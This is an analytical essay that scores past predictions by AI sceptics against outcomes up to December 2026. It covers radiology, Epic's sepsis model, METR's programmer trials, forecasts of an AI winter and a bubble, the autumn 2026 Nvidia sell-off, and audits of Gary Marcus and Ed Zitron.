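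The ten years ran out in autumn 2026, and hospitals still want radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The New York Times found that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, a shortage would have begun in the early 2020s, when the missing doctors would have finished training. Hinton told the Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

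Hinton's defence has some merit. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut the scan-reading workload by 44%. But a study at three Canadian hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans, so a 44% cut would free only about 16% of the working day (0.44 × 0.36 ≈ 0.16). Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and supervise scans, and hospitals order more scans every year. Someone who accepted everything Hinton said about images could still have predicted that the number of radiologists would rise.

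The critics had a clearer success with IBM's Watson. After the system won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM sold it as an adviser on cancer treatment. Roger Schank, an early AI researcher, called IBM's claims for Watson fraudulent while the company was still advertising it. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project that it never used to treat patients. In 2018 the news site STAT published internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations by Watson. IBM sold most of the business to an investment firm in 2022. Watson was a different kind of system from today's language models, so its failure is weak evidence about them.

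The sepsis model sold by Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, is the most instructive case because the figures are so complete. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model scored each patient's risk of it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which is a test by outsiders on patients whom the developer didn't choose. They checked the model against 38,455 stays in their own hospital:

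| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and doctors had to look into about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. Wong and colleagues also calculated how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. They found 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from chance.

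Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain part of the gap in *AI as Normal Technology*. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. Its predictions in Epic's own tests therefore relied partly on doctors having already responded to the sepsis. An alert that depends on the doctor acting first is of little use on a ward.

They use the case to show that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because complicated models are hard to check. It seems to me a poor example. Epic's model worked badly, yet hundreds of hospitals had installed it before anyone published an independent test. The model was also fairly simple, a form of logistic regression, which is a standard statistical method.

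Other sepsis tools have done better. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on one used at five hospitals, where death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours. The study was not randomized, and doctors may have confirmed alerts fastest on well-staffed wards, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. Critics who said that hospitals were buying prediction tools on the strength of the sellers' own tests were right, but the Epic figures don't show that such tools will never help.

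### Company pilots and programmers

Since August 2025, critics have often repeated that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The number comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report's claim that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value, while the vast majority had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact".

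The meaning of the 95% figure is unclear. Virtualization Review also describes it as the share of *organizations* with no return. Fortune (2025) wrote that 5% of organizations saw "transformative returns", while Estrada (2025), in the same magazine, wrote that 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". A pilot that saved a company $200,000 a year would count as a success by some of these definitions but not others. Few companies can isolate a chatbot's effect in their accounts, so "no measurable impact" may often mean that the company could not measure the effect.

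The sample was also small. According to PPC Land, the researchers looked at more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. A 5% success rate among 52 organizations means two or three successes. The 52 were not a random sample, because they included only organizations where people agreed to an interview. Even if they had been, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%.

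The 95% figure is too weak to show that anyone's forecast was right. In the report's own breakdown, 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. By that count, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. The report has no comparison group of ordinary software projects, which also fail often. According to the report, workers also used personal chatbot accounts at more than 90% of companies, though only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. Employees seem to have found uses that their managers' projects did not cover.

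METR's trial of programmers in early 2025 is much better evidence. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. The trial supported what Widder and Hicks had written a year earlier about lower productivity, and it cast doubt on surveys in which workers say that AI saves them time.

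It didn't show that AI slows down workers in general. These developers knew their code very well, so an AI assistant had less to add. A 2023 study of about 5,000 customer-support workers had already found that AI raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14%, with the largest gains for novices.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

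| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later ranges include zero, so on these numbers alone AI may have made no difference. But METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Holding back tasks can hide a real gain. For example, AI might halve the time a developer needs for five of ten tasks and make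 no difference to the rest. If the developer kept the first five out of the trial, the trial would show no gain from AI.

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some of them away. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. METR called its new data unreliable for these reasons, but still concluded in a progress report that recent models "cause material acceleration".

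METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, workers gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense because some of the work done faster may add little value, such as a polished data display that a research project didn't much need.

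Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know how badly the developers of 2025 had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. An O'Reilly article reports that the share of software builds that succeed has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low, and suggests that developers are writing more code while less of it reaches users.

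The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly clear that AI tools now make programmers faster. The claim that they slow down skilled developers had good support for less than a year. Lee Vinsel, who warned managers in 2023 about "feverish visions" of language models, has also shifted his position somewhat. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that "we *KNOW* at this point" that the tools are useful for historical research. He still thinks the media are full of hype, and he calls people's adoption of the tools "totally normal, and boring even".

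### The slow-diffusion forecast

Vinsel's title is a tribute to *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most careful forecast of slow change. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades. Their argument separates steps that people often run together:

1. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model.
2. Innovation turns the method into products.
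3. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product.
4. Diffusion is the spread of use through society, which may require new laws and differently organized companies.

Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention need not speed up the rest. Their main precedent is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line and retrained their workers.

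Their evidence about AI starts from a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, the gain in labour productivity is

**0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%, up to 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%**

which matches the range they quote. The same sum shows how quickly the estimate could change. If people used AI for 30% of their hours and it saved half the time, the gain would be 15%.

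Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's effects to be slow even if models improved rapidly, so in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they found it strange that readers disappointed by GPT-5 were coming round to their view. Because their forecast allows for rapid improvement, they avoided the mistake of predicting a plateau, and the mathematical results of 2026 don't count against them.

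The forecasters behind the scenario "AI 2027" asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, and the two answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". For the economy, this was holding up in late 2026. The economist Jason Furman wrote in November that the signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large", although spending on data centres had raised US output. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. They set no date, but a clear AI win over a good human team would refute this prediction.

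Programming fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well. Developers were at first slower with AI, but within about a year they were refusing to do paid work without it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that programmers adopt software unusually quickly, that their work is easy to test and that few laws restrict their use of AI. This is a good reply, but it implies that the speed limits are weak in some occupations, and the forecast would be more useful if they specified which ones in advance.

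Driving is one of their own examples of slow progress, and they are right that it took more than two decades. It also shows that slow diffusion can be uneven. Waymo served the public in five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 and in 13 by September 2026. A forecast that extended the pace of the first two decades would have been far too low for 2026.

The forecast of a decades-long delay is still open. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a delay as long as electricity's would last until the early 2060s. Narayanan and Kapoor have also attached a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He was honest about what would change his mind, and the condition may soon matter, given how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic in 2026.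 In November he and his colleagues were still saying that human and organizational change would determine the pace.

Some critics don't want to argue on these terms. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in schools, titled a talk that month *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Such a refusal is a position on what people ought to accept, so adoption figures can't show whether it is right.

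### How the deadline decides the verdict

Several of these claims were right for years and then failed, so the date on which someone checks them matters a great deal.

| Claim | At an earlier date | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis are not feasible | Looked right in late 2023, after the Cruise accident | Refuted |
| AI slows down experienced programmers | Supported in July 2025 | Probably false |
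| Chatbots will go on making things up | Right in 2021 | Vindicated, though training can reduce it |
| Hospitals will still need radiologists | Right in 2021, at Hinton's five-year mark | Vindicated |
| AI will change the economy only slowly | Right in 2025 | Holding, but too early to settle |

Robotaxis show how the choice of deadline affects a Brier score. Take the event "a company carries the public without drivers in at least ten US metropolitan areas". It had not happened by the end of 2025, and it happened in 2026. Imagine a critic who said every January from 2018 to 2026 that there was a 95% chance it would not happen by the end of that year. Eight of the nine forecasts came true:

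**(8 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 9 ≈ 0.10**

That looks like a good score. But another critic who said in January 2018, also with 95% confidence, that it would not happen before the end of 2026 would score 0.90, which is terrible. The two critics would have sounded much the same in any given year.

Predicting no breakthrough this year is a very different claim from predicting none in the foreseeable future. Someone who sees a 5% chance of a breakthrough each year should see only a 0.95⁹, or about 63%, chance of going nine years without one. Critics who move from the first claim to the second without lowering their confidence are making a mistake. A critic who predicted no breakthrough every year only matched a baseline that gave "no change" a 95% chance each January, and gave no warning in the one year when a warning would have been useful.

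## Predictions that investment and enthusiasm would collapse

Four well-known warnings of an AI winter or a bursting bubble appeared between 2018 and 2025, and none had a deadline. Scoring them also requires a definition of winter. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a forum essay from early 2023, gives a usable definition, which is a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. A loss of excitement alone doesn't count. The essay dates the previous winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, and gives a 5% chance of another by 2030.

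Those dates also give a baseline for how often winters begin. Two began in the 62 years from the field's founding workshop in 1956 to 2018. That is a rate of about 3% a year, or roughly a 15% chance in any five-year period.

Predictions that a bubble will burst need a separate rule, because share prices can crash while companies keep spending. A reasonable rule is to count the bubble as burst if AI shares as a group lose half their value and have not recovered a year later.

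### Piekniewski's winter

The earliest of the four is *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018), a blog post by the machine-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski that drew nearly a quarter of a million views. He was "fairly positive" that an AI winter was coming, perhaps soon. He compared forecasting one to forecasting a stock market crash, "impossible to tell precisely when it happens, but almost certain" to come.

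Piekniewski's main technical argument was that deep learning does not scale. Image classifiers built after AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used up to 100 times as much computing power, but he thought they had stopped improving much. He also pointed to driverless cars. An Uber test car had just killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Nvidia's test car could not go ten miles without a human taking over. The rest of his evidence was about enthusiasm in the field. For example, he counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a prominent deep learning researcher, and found that they had dropped from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018.

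Piekniewski's important argument was the one about scaling, and it was wrong. He based it mostly on image classification, where bigger networks had little left to gain because, by his own account, AlexNet had essentially solved the standard test. Language had far more room for improvement, and OpenAI released the first GPT two weeks after his post.

Five months later, Piekniewski (2018) checked his own forecast in *AI winter*, which few critics do. The field's main conference had sold out in minutes, but he argued that this did not contradict him because hype is "a lagging indicator of what is actually going on". Yet he had also treated fewer tweets as an early sign of the winter. By this reasoning, no level of enthusiasm could count against his forecast, since he accepted low enthusiasm as support and dismissed high enthusiasm as out of date.

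Some of his smaller claims are easier to check. He doubted that Waymo was anywhere near a serious deployment, which was reasonable in 2018, and he repeated rumours that Uber might sell its self-driving unit, which it did in 2020. He was badly wrong to be "pretty certain" that Software 2.0, the idea that people would train computers instead of programming them, would share the fate of the expert systems of the 1980s. He also wrote that no AI had solved the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but within days he had to add that OpenAI's system had solved it.

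The predicted AI winter did not come. The closest thing to one in the whole period was in 2022, when private investment in AI fell by about 27%, according to Stanford University's AI Index. ChatGPT came out that November. If Piekniewski's "fairly positive" means a probability of 80% and the deadline is five years, his squared error is 0.64, compared with 0.02 for the baseline forecast of 15%.

### Marcus's dud

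In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, published on 13 August 2023, Marcus argued that investors were valuing companies as if generative AI would create trillion-dollar markets, when its revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. The rest of the money "might never come". He expected programmers to keep paying, since they could find and fix the errors, and people who write marketing copy to do the same, but he didn't think those customers could support the valuations. He thought OpenAI might struggle to justify its $29 billion valuation, and the shares of Microsoft and Nvidia might fall. He doubted the valuations because he saw no sign that anyone would soon stop language models from making things up. If nobody did, he wrote, the bubble "could easily burst".

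Nearly every claim in the essay contains "could" or "might", and the title is a question. Marcus put the claim more firmly eleven days later in *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, where he called it a bet that ChatGPT "will turn out to be a dud" and wrote that it was not obvious he was wrong.

Marcus's prediction was wrong. By 2025 about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*. OpenAI took in about $13 billion that year, and in October a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $500 billion, 17 times the figure that Marcus had doubted. If a plain "will" is read as a 90% probability, the prediction's squared error is 0.81.

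His forecast about profits did much better. Soon after the "dud" essay, he predicted that OpenAI would lose its lead, because every company was training similar models on similar data, and that a price war would follow. Marcus (2026) could fairly write in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that prices were lower, competition was stronger and profits were still elusive. He also made a good call on Oracle. In September 2025 he named the excitement over its deal to supply OpenAI with computing power as the peak of the bubble, and Marcus (2026) reported in *Game over, man?* that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% by 16 November 2026.

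Marcus admitted that the valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected, and that he had never known when investors would notice what he thought was obvious. Without that timing, his 2023 warning gave investors very little they could use.

### A bubble already deflating

Widder and Hicks posted their essay on 16 August 2024. Unlike the other critics, they were mainly describing the present, writing that the bubble was already "slowly" deflating. Others made similar claims that month, just after technology shares had dropped. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, wrote in Fortune that the deflation would be painful but not a bad thing. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* reported that shares in the Western companies leading the AI boom had fallen 10% since July, and that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods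 and services, slightly fewer than earlier in the year.

Widder and Hicks relied on similar signs. The investment firm Sequoia Capital had asked where all the revenue was, and the head of equity research at the bank Goldman Sachs had said that AI was too expensive for what it could do. Widder and Hicks expected a gradual process in which AI's promoters "begin to lose their top spots on the NASDAQ". Ticho, a user of the social network Mastodon, was doubtful, seeing only "more and more push for it from big tech". Widder replied that the two had chosen not to use the word "pop" because deflation is slower, and that business people were growing more sceptical.

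The user was right. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company again that autumn, and a year later it was the first to be worth $5 trillion. AI shares were still setting records in October 2026, more than two years after the essay. The essay's description of August 2024 was therefore wrong. Nvidia's shares rose by three quarters during the supposed deflation, so it was not a deflation in any useful sense, though a defender could say that it was real but too slow to see. The essay partly allows for that defence, since it quotes Goldman Sachs's remark that "bubbles take a long time to burst".

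Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* came out in May 2025. Hughey (2025), in *'The AI Con' should be required reading on AI fears*, quotes its last chapter: "this bubble will burst, with luck sooner rather than later". Bender and Hanna were confident that the bubble would burst but only hoped that it would happen soon. They added that it was unlikely to be the last such bubble. Judging the forecast against a deadline of the end of 2026 requires a close look at what happened that autumn.

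### The Gartner hype cycle

Many people who expect a collapse have a particular curve in mind. Gartner, a research and consulting firm, has published it since 1995, when its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first one. The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is expectations. Every new technology is supposed to pass through five stages:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough gets attention, often before there is a product.
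2. Peak of inflated expectations: a few successes get wide publicity.
3. Trough of disillusionment: the products disappoint and interest drops.
4. Slope of enlightenment: people find out what the technology is good for.
5. Plateau of productivity: it becomes an ordinary tool.

Each year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on the hype cycle curve. These placements can be read as forecasts, because the curve implies that expectations for a technology at the peak will soon fall and expectations for one in the trough will soon recover.

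In 2016, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, published by his firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions had held up "not that well." The 1995 chart had a mixed record. According to Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), object-oriented programming became so common that nobody remarks on it, "emergent computing" disappeared, and speech recognition took decades longer than expected. Mullany also found that the charts had missed major technologies that were becoming mainstream. *Worth Reading* (2020), a post on a networking blog, highlights this lesson.

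"Artificial intelligence is losing hype" extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement and then disappointment before reaching wide use. Cloud computing, solar power and social media spread without a general bust. Of the technologies that fall into the trough of disappointment, about six in ten never recover.

Researchers disagree about how often the curve fits. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which followed it. The gap between "most" and a fifth may come partly from how each study treated technologies that drop off Gartner's chart halfway, since leaving them out would make the curve look much more reliable. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the curve in Gartner's own databases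 and also found inconsistencies.

If The Economist's estimate is about right, the curve is a poor forecasting tool for optimists. Suppose someone sees a technology in the trough and gives it a 90% chance of recovering, as the curve suggests. Four in ten recover, so the expected Brier score is

**0.4 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.49**

which is about twice as bad as answering 50% every time. Someone who ignored the drawing and said 40% would expect 0.24.

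Critics do no better with the hype cycle. In August 2024 Gartner placed generative AI past the peak and heading for the trough, as BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported. By 2025 many company bosses were disappointed with their AI projects, according to The Economist, but consumers were enthusiastic and the number of ChatGPT users had doubled since February. Investors were paying record prices. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, describes research suggesting that the trough might be shallower than many had expected. Gartner's placement fit the mood of those bosses but not that of consumers or investors. Because the cycle's vertical axis has no unit, a placement can fit some group in almost any year.

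### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record high on 6 October 2026. By 20 November they had lost nearly half their value, Bomey reported. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite was down 17.9%, and the S&P 500 was down 11.6%.

| Date | News | Market |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Two days after the US midterm elections | Sharp fall in data-centre shares |
| 20 November | Second day of trading in Anthropic's shares; report of an accounting investigation at Nvidia | Nvidia −14%, Nasdaq −5.3%, S&P 500 −3.7% |
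| 23 November | Jensen Huang returns as head of Nvidia | Nvidia +31.5% |
| 24 November | Doubts about the industry resurface | Nvidia −5.9% in early trading |
| 4 December | Reports that Nvidia will file its accounts late and that OpenAI is missing revenue targets | Nasdaq −2.4%, S&P 500 −1.5% |

Reporters named several causes for the sell-off in AI stocks. The oldest was doubt about whether AI could earn enough to justify the data centres companies were building. Borrowing had also become more expensive. The Associated Press' *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026) traced high interest rates partly to the war with Iran, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.08% in early December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). In the midterms, voters backed limits on data centres and Democrats won sweeping victories, which made investors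 expect more regulation. The Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a "wipeout" two days after the vote.

Then there was the scandal. Huang admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials accuse of having ties to Chinese intelligence. He left his post, Colette Kress took over as interim chief executive, and about two weeks after his admission he came back. Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, was examining Nvidia's accounting.

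Other facts point the opposite way. According to Bomey, Nvidia reported "runaway demand" for its chips during the sell-off and raised its forecast for 2027 revenue. Anthropic's share sale was the largest in history, and the shares ended their second day still slightly above what the first buyers had paid. The Next Web reported that by late October Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

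*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper that tests several definitions of a bubble, notes that real revenue gives a valuation some basis, though the valuation may still be too high. Nvidia's revenue is also a less independent sign of demand than it looks, because Nvidia had invested in companies that bought its chips, so some of its sales depended on its own money. Marcus called Nvidia the "bank" behind the boom and expected Kress to lend less.

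By December 1, AI shares had partly recovered from November's losses and were still rising, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), and the S&P 500 closed at 7,404. Three days later, it closed at 7,297 and the Nasdaq at 24,187, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Oracle hit its lowest price in more than three years. Some commentators expect prices to fall much further. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026) called November's plunge "a good beginning".

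So far, shares in some companies have crashed and the market as a whole has fallen moderately. It is too early to say whether AI shares meet the rule for a burst bubble, which requires a year without a recovery. This is not a winter either. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Fortune reported plans totaling up to $740 billion for 2026. If other investors cut back in proportion, a winter in 2027 would mean these four companies spending less than $370 billion.

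### What each warning was worth to a shareholder

Nvidia's share price is a rough test of the warnings. Stock splits in 2021 (four for one) and 2024 (ten for one) turned each 2018 share into 40. The stock closed at $249.28 on the last trading day before Piekniewski's post, or $6.23 adjusted for those splits.

The price after the fall depends on the day. During the sell-off EconoTimes reported a close of $145.98, then the lowest in a year. The price on 20 November was lower still, and Bomey's figures allow an estimate. If a fall of 47.5% wiped out about $2.5 trillion, the company had been worth about $5.3 trillion and was now worth about $2.8 trillion. Dividing by roughly 24.3 billion shares gives about $115. (Bomey wrote "more than" $2.5 trillion, so the true price may be a few dollars higher.)

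| Warning | Nvidia at the time | Change to $145.98 | Change to about $115 | S&P 500, to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piekniewski, May 2018 | $6.23 | 23 times as high | 18 times as high | +168% |
| Marcus, August 2023 | $40.86 | +257% | +181% | +63% |
| Widder and Hicks, August 2024 | $124.58 | +17% | −8% | +31% |
| Bender and Hanna, May 2025 | $129.93 | +12% | −11% | +24% |

Someone who sold Nvidia stock after reading Piekniewski or Marcus missed a large gain, even measured at the bottom of the crash. The stock would have had to fall about 81% from its record to return to its August 2023 price, and 97% to return to its May 2018 price.

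The later warnings did much better. On 20 November a reader who had sold in August 2024 or May 2025 was ahead. On the next trading day Nvidia rose to about $151, which put the same reader behind someone who had held the shares. For a reader who moved the money into the S&P 500, selling was the right decision at all three prices. This supports the 2024 and 2025 warnings, although the reader would have had to wait through a period when Nvidia was about 75% higher than in August 2024.

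Nvidia is only one company, and apart from Marcus none of these critics wrote about its shares in the warnings themselves. Oracle would give Marcus a far better result, since by December 2026 its shares were lower than at any time since at least late 2023, a few months after his "dud" essay. But Nvidia is the fairer test, mainly because Marcus named it in 2023, and because it was already the share that people bought when they wanted to bet on AI. (Ed Zitron makes more specific forecasts about individual companies, which need checking one at a time.)

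### Whether the fall came for the reasons given

A forecast can come true for a different reason than the forecaster gave. If a critic predicts that rust will make a bridge collapse, and the bridge collapses after a ship hits it, the critic deserves some credit only if the rust made the damage worse.

Nobody predicted the ship in this case, which was Huang's affair. Its effect on the price can be estimated from the day he came back. On 20 November Nvidia stood at 52.5% of its record, and the next trading day's gain of 31.5% took it to

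**0.525 × 1.315 ≈ 0.69**

or 69% of the record. The total loss shrank from 47.5% to 31%, so news of his return reversed about a third of it. This is a crude estimate. Shares often bounce after a panic, and Huang's return didn't remove the threat from Congress or the accounting investigation. But it suggests that the scandal mattered a great deal and that most of the fall had other causes. The dates agree, because data-centre shares were already falling sharply on 5 November, three days before Axios reported Huang's admission.

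Investors reacted so strongly to the loss of one executive partly because Nvidia was financing its own customers, and Huang was the one making those deals. Marcus accurately described this weakness in November 2026. In 2023 he had described a different one, expecting customers to leave because the models made things up, but they didn't leave. Nvidia was raising its revenue forecast while its shares fell, and no news reports attributed the fall to false answers. His claim about competition and thin profits fits better, since the reports did cite doubts about whether AI would ever earn back its costs.

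Widder and Hicks come closest on causes, and they gave a good account of what could end an AI boom. Besides errors and low productivity, they listed rising interest rates, tougher regulators and spending far ahead of revenue. Reporters named all three in some form in 2026. But the list was a poor description of conditions in August 2024, when the essay appeared. The US Federal Reserve started cutting interest rates the next month, and the boom went on.

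Piekniewski's reasons for expecting a collapse were wrong. Larger models kept getting better, and Waymo's driverless service was expanding quickly in the months when AI shares fell.

Past AI winters had a different cause from most of these predicted collapses. Fortune (2025) found that they all involved disillusionment among the people paying for the research, after promising advances failed to deliver. Investors showed some of that disillusionment in November 2026, but they mostly doubted that the spending on data centres would pay off. The models were still improving quickly, and investors could think Nvidia was too expensive without being disappointed in the technology.

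### Prices and the value of the technology

A share price is a guess about the profits that shareholders will receive, reduced because money later is worth less than money now. In the simplest textbook version, a share that will pay *D* next year, with payments growing at a rate *g*, is worth

**P = D / (r − g)**

where *r* is the return that investors demand. Take a share that will pay $5, with growth of 5% a year. If investors demand 9%, it is worth $125. If interest rates rise and they demand 10%, it is worth $100. The price has fallen by a fifth although nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

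Profits can also disappoint because the technology is good and many companies can make it. If several laboratories sell similar models, competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the benefit. Marcus predicted this, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "dud", because a price war would not last long if the product were useless and nobody bought it.

A crash is still some evidence about the technology. Share prices in October 2026 partly reflected expectations about how soon AI would transform the economy. Some investors presumably lowered theirs, and a report that OpenAI had missed its own revenue targets was a good reason to do so. But showing that people had overrated AI's abilities requires evidence about those abilities, and most of that evidence in 2026 suggested they hadn't.

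In earlier booms, share prices crashed but the technology still spread. Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill were among the many British investors who bought railway shares in the 1840s. The shares crashed, but the companies still built the lines with the money they had raised. In the dot-com crash that began in 2000, 135 large internet companies failed and the Nasdaq fell by 78%. It didn't regain its peak until 2015. By then more than three billion people were online, many of them over fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies had laid during the boom.

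AI investment may leave less behind than investment in railways or cables did. Railway lines and cables can stay in use for decades, but a data centre's chips, which account for a large part of the spending, are out of date within several years. The buildings and power connections will last longer. If spending halved in 2027, the leftover computing power would lose its value much faster than the railways did, and the companies that bought it on credit would still owe the money.

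## What audits of individual critics found

Several people have each scored one critic's forecasts. The scores vary a lot, even for the same critic. Gary Marcus gave himself seven out of seven for a list of predictions, while a reviewer he had invited gave him 3.25 out of seven for the same list.

### Luu's review of Zitron

Dan Luu chose to audit Ed Zitron in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) because no other AI sceptic seemed to be cited as widely. Someone on Reddit had posted a list of Zitron's failures, but Luu couldn't tell whether the poster had picked the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He overruled ChatGPT where he thought it had misread a post, usually in a way that made Zitron look worse.

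Luu also excluded predictions that could hardly fail. According to the Reddit list, Zitron had said that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but he had actually written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money. Luu did not count this as a success, because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other, and anyone could have made the prediction with 99.9% confidence.

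The miss that Luu examines most closely comes from a talk in November 2024. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, no longer knew how to grow. He thought this was why they were forcing AI into everything. Luu compared the claim with their revenue growth:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
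| Meta | +22% | +22% | +30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | +14% | +15% | +23% |
| Microsoft | +15% | +17% | +18% |

Profits also rose at all three. Luu grants that Meta could still be dying slowly, since Zitron gave no deadline. But Zitron was also explaining why the companies were spending on AI in 2024, and a company growing by 22% a year is not desperate for growth.

Zitron called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025 so unrealistic that the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, should lose his job over it. Alphabet reported more than 650 million monthly users in its third-quarter results that year, which Simon Willison quotes. Luu puts the year-end figure at 750 million.

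Zitron also expected language models to stop improving. The Hacker News user simianwords quotes him as writing in 2024, "I see no signs that the transformer-based architecture can do significantly more", referring to the network design behind language models. OpenAI released its first reasoning models later that year. In January 2026 Zitron said, falsely, that models were basically the same as a year before. Luu did not score that claim because it was about the past.

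Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning was as bad as his results. Zitron's evidence that Meta was dying included a fall in Facebook's users. He took that number from Similarweb, an outside firm that estimates web traffic, but Meta's own figures generally showed rising use. He also blamed one executive for making Google's search engine worse in pursuit of revenue. If that was true, Google's revenue should have risen, at least for a while. His claims also contradict each other, because if Google was desperate enough to put AI everywhere, it could easily have pushed Gemini past 500 million users.

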